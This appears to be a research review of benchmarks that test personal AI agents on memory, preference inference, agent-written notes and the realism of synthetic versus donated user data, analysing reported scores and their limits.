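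A training experiment supports a similar conclusion. The researchers generated 2,000 more practice environments and trained Qwen3.5-27B, a fairly small open model, on 1,500 successful runs collected in them. Its success rate on a single try rose from 9.8% to 33.5%, level with GPT-5.5. None of the simulated users in the training set appeared in the test, so the model must have learned something general, such as which services to check and when to stop, rather than facts about the people it was tested on.

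That general skill might be less useful outside the benchmark. The same automated process produced both the training environments and the test, and it hides conflicts and scatters clues the same way in both. A model could learn how this process constructs puzzles and do no better on a real inbox. Testing the trained model on MyPCBench or ASTRA-bench, which other people built in other ways, would help show whether the skill transfers.

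Even if length and coordination explain most of the low scores, MyPCBench and Claw-Anything may still be good tests of a personal assistant. Real people have long histories in many accounts, and an assistant that can't cope with them will fail its user. The cause of the low scores matters more for deciding how to improve agents. If agents stop too early or skip an app, general progress on long tasks should help with personal ones too, as the rapid rise in MyPCBench scores suggests. That progress may not help agents that fail because they misunderstand the person.

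Researchers could measure how much personal inference adds to a task's difficulty by comparing agents' scores on two versions of each task that require the same apps, records and number of steps. In one version, the user would ask the agent to book their usual restaurant and invite the people they normally take there. In the other, the user would name the restaurant and the guests, but the agent would still have to look up the same records to confirm a date or a price.

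*PersonaCUABench* (2026) uses a related design. It runs every task once with the original request and once for each of four simulated users, keeping the environment and scoring the same. This can show whether an agent serves some kinds of people better than others. But because the environment stays fixed, it doesn't show how performance changes as a person's history gets longer or spreads over more accounts.

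## Can agents learn habits and preferences from weeks of records?

As a person's history grows, an agent has more to search and has to use what it finds in different ways. It may have to remember an old fact (recall), use the latest version of a fact that has changed (updating), or infer a pattern that nobody wrote down (profiling).

Recalling a past fact, finding its latest version and inferring a habit are different tasks. *MobileMem* (2026) describes an example from LongMemEval, a 2024 test of chat assistants. A traveller tells the assistant in September 2022 about qualifying for Premier Silver, a frequent-flyer status at United Airlines, and in May 2023 about reaching Premier Gold. The test question is which status the traveller held before the current one, so the assistant has to recall Silver. To help with a booking form, it would need the latest status, Gold. If the traveller wanted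 "my usual seat", it would have to infer which seat that is from a dozen old bookings.

Software that is good at one of these can be bad at another. If it overwrites a user's Silver status with Gold, it will always give the current status but never the earlier one. If it keeps both without dates, it might give either. Profiling also depends on records that look worthless on their own, such as the seat number on a flight two years ago. A system that saves only important facts would probably discard them.

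### Tests of conversation memory

Most research in this area is on memory systems, which save notes or passages from past conversations and fetch the relevant ones later. The usual test is LoCoMo (2024), which *The Sleeping Agent* (2026) describes as 10 long dialogues with 1,986 questions. Each dialogue averages about 600 turns and 16,000 tokens, or roughly 12,000 English words.

LoCoMo was hard for the models of its time. *Beyond Recall* (2026) lists the original scores as 32.1% for GPT-4-turbo, 41.4% for the best RAG system and 87.9% for people. By April 2026, *Synthius-Mem* (2026) reported 94.4%. Supermemory (2026), a company that sells a memory system, reports 93.0% on LoCoMo and 94.0% on the shorter version of LongMemEval.

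The human figure is an F1 score, which here measures how many words an answer shares with the reference, while the 94.4% is an accuracy. Comparing them therefore doesn't show that memory systems now remember better than people. Scores on the two measures can differ widely. The best system on MobileMem's larger dataset scores 39.4% when an LLM judge marks its answers and 12.2% on F1.

Scores also depend on which questions researchers include. LoCoMo has trick questions that the conversations don't answer, and a system gets full credit for replying that it has no information. *The Sleeping Agent* leaves out all 434 because that rule rewards a system for losing information. Results from MobileMem's text-only dataset support this concern. With GPT-4.1-mini, LangMem had the lowest overall score of nine systems, at 24.8%, but the highest on unanswerable questions, at 76.4%. Mem0 (2026), another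 vendor, notes that companies dispute several of the published scores, and that at least one has published two different scores for itself.

LoCoMo mainly tests recall, including questions that combine several facts or involve dates. LongMemEval has 500 questions over much longer histories, about 115,000 or 1.5 million tokens, and also tests whether an agent can update what it remembers. Hu, Wang and McAuley (2026), in *Evaluating Memory in LLM Agents via Incremental Multi-Turn Interactions*, classify LongMemEval as testing only retrieval, because most of its questions mainly require finding the right passage. But an agent that finds both of the traveller's messages still has to work out which status is current.

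Neither test covers habits that the user never states. *Locomo-Plus* (Li, Guo and colleagues) comes closer by testing whether a model remembers a goal or value when a later request doesn't mention it. For example, someone who said in March that they were saving for a deposit might ask for a good restaurant in June.

### What the newer benchmarks add

MemoryAgentBench, a benchmark by Hu and colleagues, tests recall and updating. It feeds documents, novels and conversations to the agent in pieces, the way messages arrive. To test updating, it gives the agent a true fact and later a false replacement, with instructions to prefer the newer one. The agent might then have to name the country where a certain tool was created. Because the replacement is false, a model that answers from what it learned in training gets the question wrong.

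With personal data, an agent often has to judge whether the newest record is correct, and the instruction to prefer newer facts leaves this out. A delivery confirmation from yesterday may contain the user's old address because the shop copied it from an order placed before they moved.

*MemArena* (Zhang and Ma, 2026) mainly tests recall and reasoning about what the assistant recalls. It simulates 50 people talking to one another over 15 days and limits each assistant to what its own user would have heard. Replacing one memory system with another improved accuracy by more than 21 points, while moving to a much larger model added at most 4.4. The benchmark also tests whether assistants protect confidential facts. When the researchers supplied the right passages, the model often leaked these facts. With the other memory systems, the assistant mostly failed to find the protected fact, so the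 absence of a leak is not evidence that it can keep information confidential.

*MemU-Bench* (2026) tests recall by having agents complete tasks. Each agent first builds a memory from a simulated user's phone history, then receives one of 118 vague tasks that it can complete only by recovering a fact the task leaves out.

*LifeBench* (Cheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests all three demands. It simulates a year of people's lives and generates the messages, calendar entries, notes, photos and health records that each day would leave. Its 2,003 questions include the time of a particular gym session (recall), the running total of swims (updating) and the user's usual gym routine (profiling). Some questions have no answer, such as how many bottles of milk the user drank on 8 May.

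The best memory system answered 55.2% of LifeBench questions correctly. *RL-Guided Temporal Localization for Dual-Channel Retrieval in Long-Horizon Agent Memory* (2026) contrasts this with scores of around 90% on the conversation tests. The difficulty of learning habits can't be the whole reason for the lower score, because a LifeBench history also mixes many kinds of record and averages 3.66 million tokens, more than 200 times as long as a LoCoMo dialogue.

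MobileMem's larger dataset, MobileMem-Omni, also tests all three, with a separate score for each. It has 16 users, eight of them based on interviews with volunteers, and 7,415 questions about the users' synthetic conversations and images. The table gives the percentage of correct answers with GPT-5.4-mini as the underlying model.

| Memory method | Recalling one fact | Updated facts | Unstated preferences | Unanswerable questions |
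|---|---|---|---|---|
| EverMemOS | 47.0 | 46.8 | 60.3 | 7.0 |
| LightMem | 37.4 | 38.2 | 46.3 | 19.2 |
| Mem0 | 26.9 | 27.3 | 44.0 | 7.1 |
| History placed in the prompt | 17.2 | 21.5 | 34.0 | 18.1 |
| Simple text search | 24.9 | 16.5 | 8.6 | 7.4 |

Four of these five methods did better on unstated preferences than on single facts. This may be because a preference affects many records, so an agent can miss several and still infer the preference, or because many preferences are easy to guess without the records. A no-context baseline would help separate these explanations, but *MobileMem* doesn't include one.

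EverMemOS has the highest scores on everything except unanswerable questions. It almost always answers these when it should respond that the answer is unknown, so a user who relied on it would often get confident answers that their records don't support.

A smaller experiment shows that a system can save a fact and still fail to retrieve it. The MobileMem team took ten LongMemEval questions and surrounded the relevant messages with new ones on similar subjects, which are common in real mailboxes. EverMemOS then got the question about United wrong, though it had answered it correctly before. It still had a note about Premier Silver, but its search returned a vague remark about the airline's "mid-tier elite band" and mentions of gold status with Hilton, Marriott and American Express.

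### Forty-two people's preferences

The people in these tests are at least partly simulated, so whoever wrote the records also decided each person's habits. JARVIS-Bench, from November 2026, takes its answers from real people. In *Benchmarking Personal Intelligence Agents on Long-Horizon Real-User Daily Traces*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) had 70 participants log their meals, work, sleep, shopping, exercise and entertainment in a mobile web app. Some entries included photographs, moods or a note that the person would have liked help.

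Of the 70, 14 logged too little, 6 didn't finish the survey and 8 didn't confirm that the completed record resembled their life. The other 42 logged for 28 to 44 days. Each answered 100 multiple-choice questions about their preferences in areas such as food, work, leisure, shopping and travel. The released records have about 440 events per person, but roughly half are synthetic, so the gains below may be larger than a log of only real events would produce.

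The model receives the records as text and predicts the person's answer to each question. It doesn't have to open apps, search for files or press buttons, so a low score can't come from trouble operating the device. JARVIS-Bench therefore tests profiling more directly than HippoCamp's profiling questions, where the agent also had to find the evidence.

Zhang and colleagues tested 54 models with five amounts of information: nothing, the first 14 days of the log, the full log, the log plus a written profile of the person, and all of that plus a summary of the person's survey answers. The table shows the percentage of questions that a selection of models answered correctly. Random guessing would score 25%.

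| Model | No data | First 14 days | Full log | Log and profile | Log, profile and survey summary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 54 models | 34.8 | 45.4 | 47.2 | 50.7 | 61.7 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 35.0 | 51.2 | 55.0 | 58.9 | 73.2 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 35.4 | 50.0 | 54.0 | 57.2 | 70.0 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 36.6 | 49.4 | 52.7 | 55.7 | 69.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 34.8 | 46.4 | 47.8 | 52.0 | 64.5 |
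| Claude Opus 4.8 | 35.5 | 45.5 | 47.0 | 50.3 | 59.9 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 35.2 | 43.5 | 32.8 | 40.3 | 50.0 |

Models averaged 34.8% with no data about the person, presumably because some answers are common. The full log raised the average to 47.2%. Most of this gain came from the first two weeks, and the remaining two to four weeks added less than two points. Two weeks may reveal most of the habits such a log can show, or the models may use longer records poorly. The second explanation clearly applies to Qwen3.5-9B, which did worse with the full log than with none.

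GPT-6 Astra had the best score with the log alone, 55.0%. It scored 35.0% without any data, so the log raised its score by 20 points, about 31% of the 65 points it had been missing. It learned something about these people, but it still got 45% of the questions wrong.

Its 73.2% comes from the last column, where the model also has a summary of the person's answers to the same 100 questions. The summary is deliberately vague and doesn't repeat any question, but an ordinary assistant wouldn't have one. Zhang and colleagues present this level as an upper limit. The 55.0% is the better guide to what a model can infer from a log.

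Newer models usually did better, but Claude Opus fell at the top level from 64.5% in version 4.5 to 59.9% in version 4.8. With the log alone, the two versions scored 47.8% and 47.0%, a difference within the margin of error. Opus 4.8 therefore seems to have been worse at using the summary, not at reading a person's behaviour. The settings may also have contributed, because Zhang and colleagues ran Opus 4.5 at its default reasoning effort and used a low setting for other models on the same cloud service where they could. Opus 5.5 later reached 69.5%.

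Another experiment removed one type of event from the log at a time. Removing leisure events lowered the scores of three sizes of GPT-5 by an average of 12.8 points on questions about leisure, while removing entries for waking, napping and going to bed lowered them by only 0.7 points on questions about daily routine. An agent may not need every kind of record to learn a habit, since it could infer that someone gets up late from a work log that starts at noon.

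The benchmark also tests whether a model can tell how someone felt during an event. GPT-5 had the best score, correctly classifying 69.9% of 123 events as positive, negative or mixed from a text description. But 78 of the events were positive, so a program that always answered "positive" would have scored 63.4%.

### Predicting when someone wants help

A personal agent that offers help unprompted has to know when the user would welcome it. In JARVIS-Bench, participants marked the events where they would have liked help and said why. Zhang and colleagues tested ten models from the Qwen, Gemma and GPT-5 families on 254 events from 15 people, who wanted help with 111 of them.

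The score is F1, as in HippoCamp, but it compares the agent's offers of help with the ones the person wanted. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B scored 70.5% when the researchers pooled all 254 events, and 45.1% when they calculated F1 for each person and averaged the 15 results.

The two averages differ because pooling weights each person by their number of events, while the per-user average weights everyone equally. Suppose Ana has 40 events and wanted help at 30 of them, while Ben and Chloe have five events each and wanted help once. An agent offers help at all of Ana's events and none of Ben's or Chloe's.

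| Person | Wanted offers made | Unwanted offers | Wanted offers missed | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 30 | 10 | 0 | 86% |
| Ben | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0% |
| Chloe | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0% |
| All events pooled | 30 | 10 | 2 | 83% |

The average of the three people's scores is only 29%. The pooled score is useful to a company that wants to know how the agent does across all the events it handles. Someone deciding whether to use the agent would learn more from the per-user average, and still more from the spread of individual scores. The per-user average is less stable, though, because one missed event can take a person like Ben from 100% to zero.

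Whether events are pooled or averaged by user also changes the ranking. With text descriptions, GPT-5-Nano ranked last of the ten models when events were pooled, at 53.8%, but first when results were averaged by user, at 52.1%.

Even 70.5% is only 9.7 points above what an agent would score by offering help at every one of the 254 events. That agent would have a recall of 100% and a precision of 43.7%, for a pooled F1 of 60.8%. When given text descriptions, four of the ten models scored below this baseline, and three more were less than four points above it. The best model's stated reason matched the person's own only 27.0% of the time.

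People want help much less often in ordinary life than in this test. Participants marked only about 5% of their real log entries as times when they wanted help, compared with 44% of the test events. An agent that made 80% of the wanted offers and also interrupted at 40% of the other events would have an F1 of about 69% on the test, close to the best model's. Over 1,000 ordinary events, the same agent would make 40 welcome offers and 380 unwelcome ones.

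### Who decides what the right answer is?

In JARVIS-Bench, the right answer is whatever the participant chose, so Zhang and colleagues treat the participant as scoring 100%. They don't report how well another person could do because, they argue, a stranger can't know someone's preferences better than that person does.

That is a good reason not to let a stranger set the answers, but a stranger's score would still show how much can be learned from the log. If careful readers of the same log also got 55%, GPT-6 Astra would be doing about as well as the evidence allows, but if they got 80%, it would be missing a lot. A close friend's score would be useful too, since people often choose assistants based on what friends know.

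People may also answer the same question differently at different times. Someone might choose "a quiet evening in" on Monday and "dinner with friends" on Friday. Asking participants the same questions a few weeks later would show how stable their answers are. If they repeated only 85% of their answers, a score of 73.2% would be much closer to the practical limit than it appears.

What people say can also differ from what they do. Suppose a participant says in a survey that they prefer to cook, but their log shows takeaways four nights a week. An agent predicting tonight's dinner should expect a takeaway, but one helping with the weekly shopping might do better to rely on the survey, because the person may be trying to change. The log and the survey are both valid, and which one the agent should use depends on what the user wants from it.

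The four-choice format hides some of this uncertainty. A model gets no credit for declining to answer, so it should always guess, whereas a real assistant could ask the user.

Users can settle questions about their own preferences, such as whether they like keeping old letters, but not general claims, such as whether throwing things away is bad for everyone. An assistant that records both as facts about the user can cause problems later.

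### When an agent's notes become evidence

Many personal agents write notes about their users and read them in later conversations. These notes, including any mistakes in them, become part of the personal context alongside the messages and receipts.

*Agents Don't Just Agree, They Remember* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tests this with a benchmark called PASB. In one task, a user who runs an organizing business insists that people should never discard belongings and should catalogue everything, a method the user calls Sentimental Archiving. The agent notes that the user prefers this method. In a new conversation, the user asks for a decluttering guide for clients without mentioning the method. The agent tells the clients to catalogue every item under Sentimental Archiving.

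Each of the 1,600 tasks has a five-turn conversation containing a doubtful claim, then three neutral questions in a new session. The researchers erased the first conversation, so the claim could reach the new session only through the agent's notes. They ran sixteen models in two agent programs, OpenClaw and Hermes-Agent. An LLM judge scored how much the later answers relied on the claim, and a score of 3 or more out of 5 counted as a failure.

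The failure rate was 68.1% when the agent had saved the claim and 35.6% when it hadn't. The second rate is above zero because an answer can agree with the claim by coincidence, even when the new session contains no trace of it. The difference of 32.5 points is therefore a better measure of the notes' effect than the 68.1% alone. It is still imperfect, because the agents chose what to save and may have saved claims they were already inclined to accept. Among runs of the same task, the difference is still 28.4 points.

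The notes often changed the claim. In 38.8% of runs, the agent recorded it with more authority than the user had given it, for example by turning an opinion into a settled fact or a standing instruction. In 25.0%, the note left out where the claim came from. An agent that later reads "discarding belongings is harmful" can't tell whether it came from research or from a passing remark by the user.

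Claims also affected answers about unrelated subjects. When the later questions were about a different area of life, the failure rate was 43.4% with a saved note and 17.8% without.

Failure rates fell between the previous and latest generations of four model families, from 75.9% to 40.8% with a saved note and from 47.3% to 16.8% without one. Mao and colleagues point out that a note now multiplies the failure rate by 2.4, up from 1.6. The ratio rose because the failure rate fell proportionally more without a note than with one, but the gap between the two shrank slightly, from 28.6 to 24.0 percentage points.

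The researchers tried several remedies on one model, MiniMax-M3. In Hermes-Agent, the failure rate on later questions about the same subject was 36.3%. It fell to 33.6% if the user took back the claim in conversation, and to 30.3% if the user asked the agent to correct or delete the note. Telling the agent to treat all its notes as unverified worked best, at 27.8%, but it might also make the agent doubt true and useful notes, such as one about a nut allergy. Strongly instructing the agent not to save the claim reduced failures to about the level of runs with no note.

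A note can also be accurate when the agent writes it and wrong later. Suppose that in June an agent works out from receipts that the user usually eats Thai food on Fridays, and saves the note "The user's usual Friday dinner is Thai." By October the user has ordered ramen nine Fridays in a row. When they ask for "my usual Friday dinner", the note matches those words more closely than the ramen receipts do. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) warns that an old summary can override fresh evidence in this way because a search finds it more easily.

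If the agent then orders Thai food and the user doesn't object, the order leaves a new receipt. The next time the agent checks the user's habits, it will count its own mistake as evidence that the user likes Thai food. To avoid this, it would need to record which orders it chose itself, and keep the date and supporting receipts with each note so it could recheck the note later.

A benchmark that resets everything before each task can't detect such errors, because they take at least two sessions to appear. *Recall or Recheck?* (2026) describes a phone benchmark that controls when the agent forms a memory and what has changed on the phone since. Some of its tasks depend on the memory, some on the phone's current state and some on both, so the agent has to decide whether its memory is enough.

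## How close are personal benchmarks to real personal devices?

It is hard to test agents on real personal data. Few people will publish their own mail, bank records and photographs, and making a collection safe to publish usually removes much of what made it personal. Tan, Yang and colleagues (2025) explain that privacy concerns keep academic researchers from getting direct access to such data, so their benchmark, *PersonaBench*, uses invented users with invented documents.

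An agent can score higher or lower on an invented or edited device than it would on a real one. Tidy records make a task too easy, while an inbox full of deliberate traps may make it too hard.

### What earlier collections gave up

This dilemma predates language-model agents. In 2009, Jinyoung Kim and Bruce Croft wanted to compare programs for searching desktop computers, so they built "pseudo-desktops" from public material. They collected emails connected with a particular person from a web standards body's public mailing lists, then added pages, PDFs and slides from web searches about that person. A program wrote each query by picking a document and drawing words from it. Anyone could repeat the experiment, but the files were about the person, not ones the person had chosen to keep. The queries were also too easy because they used the document's own words, while people looking for their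 own files often remember the occasion but forget the wording.

The Enron emails come from real inboxes, with all their clutter. But the employees never agreed to publication, and researchers can't ask them which message they would have been looking for. The version most researchers use has no attachments and leaves out some messages that employees asked to have removed. It covers only email, from people at one company more than twenty years ago.

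In the Lifelog Search Challenge, an annual contest that began in 2018, teams race to find a described moment in a volunteer's record of daily life, mostly photographs from a wearable camera. The 2022 collection covers 18 months but only one person, and the organisers blurred faces and readable text. Zhang and colleagues note that lifelog collections often come from one person or a small group, and that their questions are usually about recorded events and seldom about preferences. Larger collections of real behaviour tend to cover a single area, such as health or shopping.

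### HippoCamp's edited files

To build HippoCamp, Yang and colleagues first interviewed more than 100 people, for 60 to 90 minutes each, about how they organise and look for their files. Contributors needed at least 500 files in at least ten formats, covering at least three months. At least two separate files also had to support each key fact about a contributor. The researchers turned away people with "profile holes", whose files didn't contain enough evidence to check claims about them.

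Because of that last rule, HippoCamp's scores probably overstate how well agents would do on an ordinary laptop. Someone who pays in cash, keeps appointments in their head and deletes old mail leaves a lot of gaps in their files, and the right response to many questions about them would be that the files don't contain the answer. But a benchmark needs answers that someone can check, so some screening is hard to avoid.

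Yang and colleagues then merged the files of several people into each of the three users. Any two contributors would have had at least 1,000 files combined, but the merged users average roughly 700 each, so many of each contributor's files must be missing. Having fewer files also makes searching easier.

Merging could make other tasks harder. One person's holiday might leave tickets, photographs and a message asking a neighbour to feed the cat. If the tickets on Bei's computer came from one contributor and the photographs from another, an agent would have fewer connections to follow. The researchers also checked the merged files for incompatible dates, names and projects, and moved or removed files that conflicted. This keeps each user believable, but real computers contain conflicts, such as two dates for the same appointment. Conflicting records made agents much less likely to succeed in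 Claw-Anything, so removing them probably makes scores too high.

Privacy required further changes. HippoCamp's description mentions "real-world files", but all the privacy-relevant content was either generated by an image-generation model or reproduced without identifying details. The researchers also removed identifying metadata, including GPS coordinates, which makes some questions harder than they would be on a real device. A phone's photographs normally record where they were taken, which would help considerably in answering "How long was my last stay in Japan?" Generated content may make some questions easier, because a model asked for a running log will probably write a clear and complete one. Yang and colleagues don't report how much of the material is generated or reproduced, so it is hard to tell how large either effect is.

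Adam and Victoria also needed contracts and financial statements, which people in their jobs rarely keep on personal devices because of confidentiality, so the researchers added documents from two existing benchmarks, FinanceBench and LegalBench-RAG. They rewrote the legal material to remove real names and cases, but Victoria still has the questions about Walmart and Apple, which models may be able to answer from training. That would inflate her factual scores. The added documents also give systems more to search through. The Walmart report that standard RAG retrieved for the question about health was probably one of them, though a real analyst's laptop might well contain the same report.

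### The television character

Michael Scott was a practical choice for MyPCBench. Jang and colleagues' coding agents could draw on *The Office* for a large, consistent supply of friends, colleagues and routines, without risking any real person's privacy. But every model tested was probably trained on text about him, and every agent's instructions include his name.

A model trained on text about the show can identify Jim, Pam and Holly without reading Michael's messages. On a stranger's computer, it would have to work out who people are from the messages. This should make scores too high on tasks that depend on relationships, such as deciding whom to invite to a screening of Michael's film. It should matter much less for tasks about his bank balance or usual tip, which never come up in the show. Knowledge of the show could also mislead an agent, because Michael eventually moves to Colorado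 with Holly, but the benchmark has him still living in Scranton in 2026.

Researchers could measure the advantage by giving Michael and his friends invented names, as Gu and colleagues did with the documents in SynthWorlds. They would also have to change the jokes and film titles, since a model could recognise Michael from those alone. If scores stayed the same, the choice of character would matter little.

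The way his records fit together may matter more than his fame. They all come from one master file, so an event like the dinner at Cooper's leaves every record it should. In real life, some of those records may be missing because someone else booked the table, the user paid in cash, or nobody wrote anything down. MyPCBench agents have to connect records across apps, but the records they need are nearly always there, which makes scores too high.

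The master file also has a section of planted contradictions, which test whether an agent reads every source. If these are more common than contradictions in real records, they make scores too low. Nobody seems to have counted how often a real person's calendar conflicts with their messages, so the right number is hard to know.

Michael is also already logged in to all 17 web apps. A real assistant may have to deal with an expired session or a code sent to the user's phone. Jang and colleagues acknowledge that his data is deliberately low in sensitivity. The benchmark therefore can't show whether an agent that reads Michael's emails would refuse to open a real person's medical results, or would mention them in a message to the wrong person.

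### Tasks that start from the data

On a real phone, the request comes first, and the records may not contain what the agent needs. For iOSWorld, Jang and colleagues instead had a coding agent read the apps' source code and Jordan Avery's data, then write tasks based on what was there. Human reviewers corrected tasks that asked for nonexistent flight routes or misnamed a dish.

Those corrections make the test fair, but real users make the same mistakes. Someone might ask for "that spicy noodle thing" when the menu calls it dan dan mian, or for a direct flight that the airline dropped last year. A good assistant would notice the problem and suggest the nearest match. iOSWorld's tasks are all possible as worded, which probably inflates its scores. MyPCBench began with requests from real users, but its reviewers also confirmed that every name in a task exists in Michael's data and that the computer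 contains everything the agent needs to answer.

The imitation apps could make scores too low. A model may have learned from training where WhatsApp keeps its search button, but its training data didn't include QuickChat, the version that Jang and colleagues built. How much this matters depends on how closely each copy follows the original.

iPrefBench inherits Jordan's data, and Ning and colleagues derived its simulated user's preferences from the same app records, sorting them into 13 areas such as finances, dining and fitness. Jordan's answers should therefore agree with Jordan's past behaviour, so an agent seldom has to deal with a user who says one thing and does another.

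A language model writes nearly everything in *Claw-Anything*. The process starts with an invented person and repeatedly picks a template for a meaningful or irrelevant event. The model adapts each template and updates the person's accounts. Finally, another simulation produces the request, the reference solution and the grader. This makes it easy to vary the length of a history or the amount of noise, which would be almost impossible with real people.

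On a real device, an email that is irrelevant to today's request was relevant to something else, and it may mention the same people and places. Noise generated from templates is too easy to ignore if an agent can recognise a discarded draft as typical filler. Conflicts between records, however, may be more frequent in a benchmark than on a real device, because the designers wanted to test them. These two errors could partly cancel out, but they may not. A model trained on data from the same generator also has an advantage.

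Designers also remove ambiguity that real users face. *SentinelBench* (Maldaner, Fourney and colleagues, 2026) tests agents that watch an account and act when something happens. One task asked the agent to report any message about a failure in a site's payment system. Some background messages described errors on the checkout page that might have had the same cause, so it was unclear whether they counted. The researchers decided that such ambiguity was outside the benchmark's scope and replaced the messages.

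### Are simulated people too typical?

SentinelBench's main user, Chris Taylor, is one of 100 people that generative models helped invent. He is a 29-year-old product associate in San Francisco who describes himself as "trying to build useful things". His profile on the academic site lists him as a PhD candidate with 1,569 citations. Together, these details read more like several plausible biographies combined than one person's life, though such a person could exist.

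Zhang and colleagues cite more systematic evidence from SimBench, which Hu, Baumann and colleagues released in 2025. It combines 20 datasets of human responses, on subjects from moral dilemmas to economic choices, and asks models to predict how a group of people answered. The best model scored 40.8, on a scale where 100 is a perfect match and 0 is no better than assuming that every answer is equally common. Training models to follow instructions improved their predictions on questions where most people agree, but worsened them where people differ. The models had particular trouble predicting the answers of specific demographic groups.

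Another study they cite, *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* by Peng, Gui and colleagues, looked at individuals. It built a model, or "twin", of each participant from that person's answers to more than 500 questions, then compared the twin's answers with the person's in 19 new studies. The average correlation between them was about 0.2, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no relationship. The twins also differed less from one another than the people did.

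The results of both studies suggest that simulated people will be too typical, although neither study tested whether a model can invent believable phone data. Newer models may do better, and a benchmark's user doesn't have to match any living person. If a model gives a user the habits that most people have, another model can guess those habits without reading the records, which makes profiling scores too high. A no-context baseline would reveal this fault, because the agent would do well without the user's data. It can't reveal another fault, where the records state a habit more clearly than a real person's records would.

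### What happens without the synthetic events?

JARVIS-Bench can be checked directly because it marks which events are real. It keeps the 42 participants' own entries word for word. To fill the gaps between them, a language model first condensed each person's profile and 100 survey answers into a summary. Later steps used that summary to plan each day and write the missing events. These steps also added clues to about 20 of each person's survey answers, such as a late dinner or an errand done in an unusual order.

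This is somewhat circular, because the tested model has to predict survey answers from a log that includes information from those answers. Zhang and colleagues therefore repeated the test for four models with only the real events. The table gives the percentage of survey questions each model answered correctly.

| Model | No data | Real events only | Real and synthetic events |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 34.7 | 38.1 | 49.1 |
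| Qwen3.6-27B | 36.0 | 38.6 | 49.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 33.8 | 38.7 | 44.7 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 35.2 | 30.8 | 32.8 |

Compared with having no data, Gemini 3 Pro gained 14.4 points with the full log and 3.4 points with only the real events, so about three quarters of its improvement depended on events that never happened. That share was about 80% for Qwen3.6-27B and about 55% for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that the synthetic events make the evidence denser but don't create it. They point out that removing the events lowered scores by only 3 to 6 points when the models also had the summary of the survey answers. But in that condition, the models could get much of the same information from the summary. The test with the log alone is more informative. In that test, the synthetic events accounted for most of the difference for the three stronger models.

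The synthetic events add no new observations of a person, so anything they reveal must come from the survey answers, the profile or the real entries. Some of the improvement may be legitimate, if the generated text only makes a pattern in the real log easier to notice. The experiment can't separate this effect from survey answers leaking into the log. A cleaner test would generate the missing events from the real entries alone.

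The three stronger models also scored within 0.6 points of one another on the real events, so the real log barely distinguished them. GPT-6 Astra was not among the four models, and its 55.0% with the full log could be much lower on real events alone.

A real phone could still reveal a lot about its owner. The participants had to type or photograph their entries, and they made only about 220 real entries each over four to six weeks. A phone records messages, payments and movements automatically, often for years. JARVIS-Bench's scores are probably higher than they would be on the diaries people actually kept, but could be lower than they would be with everything on their phones.

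Another check changed the model that wrote the synthetic events. GPT-5-mini wrote the originals, which might favour other OpenAI models, so the researchers had Qwen3.6-Plus write new events for 15 participants. They then tested five models in the condition that includes the survey summary. The order of the models didn't change, but all five scored lower, by 1.8 to 4.7 points. There was no clear pattern of models scoring better on events written by a model from the same family. GPT-5 lost 4.4 points and Qwen3.6-27B lost only 1.8, which would fit such a pattern, but Gemini 3 Pro lost 4.7 and Gemma 4 31B lost 1.8, and neither is related to either writer. The choice of writer seems to affect the scores more than the ranking, at least for these five models.

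Excluding the eight participants who didn't confirm that the completed log resembled their life was a sensible safeguard, but it may also have raised the scores, because people who are hard to simulate may be hard to predict.

### Four ways to get better data

Researchers can improve the simulations, ask people to donate data, test agents on users' own devices, or study agents in everyday use, but none of these approaches is best in every respect.

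| Approach | Realism | Repeatability | Privacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated users | Limited to what the designers think to include | Anyone can rerun the same test | No real person's data |
| Donated data | Real events, but edited and from willing people | Good, unless a donor withdraws | Depends on the editing |
| Tests on a user's own device | The person's actual data | Only while the user keeps a copy of the device's state | Strong if the model also runs on the device |
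| Field trials | Real data, requests and consequences | Poor, because people's lives change | Users must trust whoever runs the agent |

PersonaBench uses simulated users. Tan and colleagues found that RAG systems struggled with questions about these users even when given the full set of documents.

*ProfileFoundry* (Selvam and Ghosh, 2026) addresses the step before that. It provides structured records of 100,000 invented adults in eight countries, which other researchers can turn into emails, forms or memories. The software designs each household first, then fills in its members, so that a married couple share an address and their wedding dates agree. When two working adults in a household could plausibly have the same employer, the software gives them the same one a quarter of the time.

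ProfileFoundry's profiles still contain little detail about each person. The release has 709,228 life events, about seven per person, whereas Michael Scott has 1,812 bank transactions. The only children in the households are adults living with their parents. Hand-written rules determine jobs and credit scores, and the researchers didn't calibrate those rules against outside data. They say ProfileFoundry "is not a population-fidelity model", so it can't show how often a problem would occur among real people.

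It could still help answer narrower questions. A researcher could create two people with the same surname, address and employer, write a medical letter for one of them, and test whether an agent attributes it to the other. The structured record would show whose letter it is. This experiment could isolate the kind of mistake ChatGPT Agent Mode made when it attributed the user's health routine to a pet, and it wouldn't need a realistic photograph collection.

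HippoCamp and JARVIS-Bench both use donated data. HippoCamp's contributors gave explicit consent, inspected the edited files and could withdraw at any time. If someone withdrew, the researchers would remove that person's files from the merged users. But nobody can recall copies that other people have already downloaded, and removing files would make new scores hard to compare with old ones.

An inbox also contains messages from friends, relatives and doctors, but only its owner signed the consent form. Replacing the other people's names only partly protects them, because a friend may still recognise them from the events described.

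Editing can also remove the information a personal benchmark is meant to test. JARVIS-Bench replaces calendar dates with day numbers and bars weekday names from the synthetic text. A model might notice that someone orders ramen every seven days, but it could seldom tell from the log that the day is Friday. A question about the "usual Friday dinner" would therefore be harder than with the original records.

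A test on the user's device could keep those details, because only the scores would need to leave the device. In 2019, Wang, Mathews and colleagues at Google described a system of this kind for a phone keyboard with tens of millions of users. Phones compared a general language model with a version adapted to their owner's typing, and Google received the performance figures but not the text. The adapted version performed better for a significant fraction of users.

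Predicting the next word is unusually easy to test this way, since the user types the correct answer a moment later. When an agent is asked how long its user spent in Japan, the correct answer doesn't appear on its own, so the user would have to write some questions and mark the replies. The strongest models also run in company data centres, so testing one would send parts of the user's files to the provider, even if the researchers saw only a score. Each agent would also have to work on a copy of the user's accounts, or stop before sending or buying anything, so that its actions didn't change the next agent's test.

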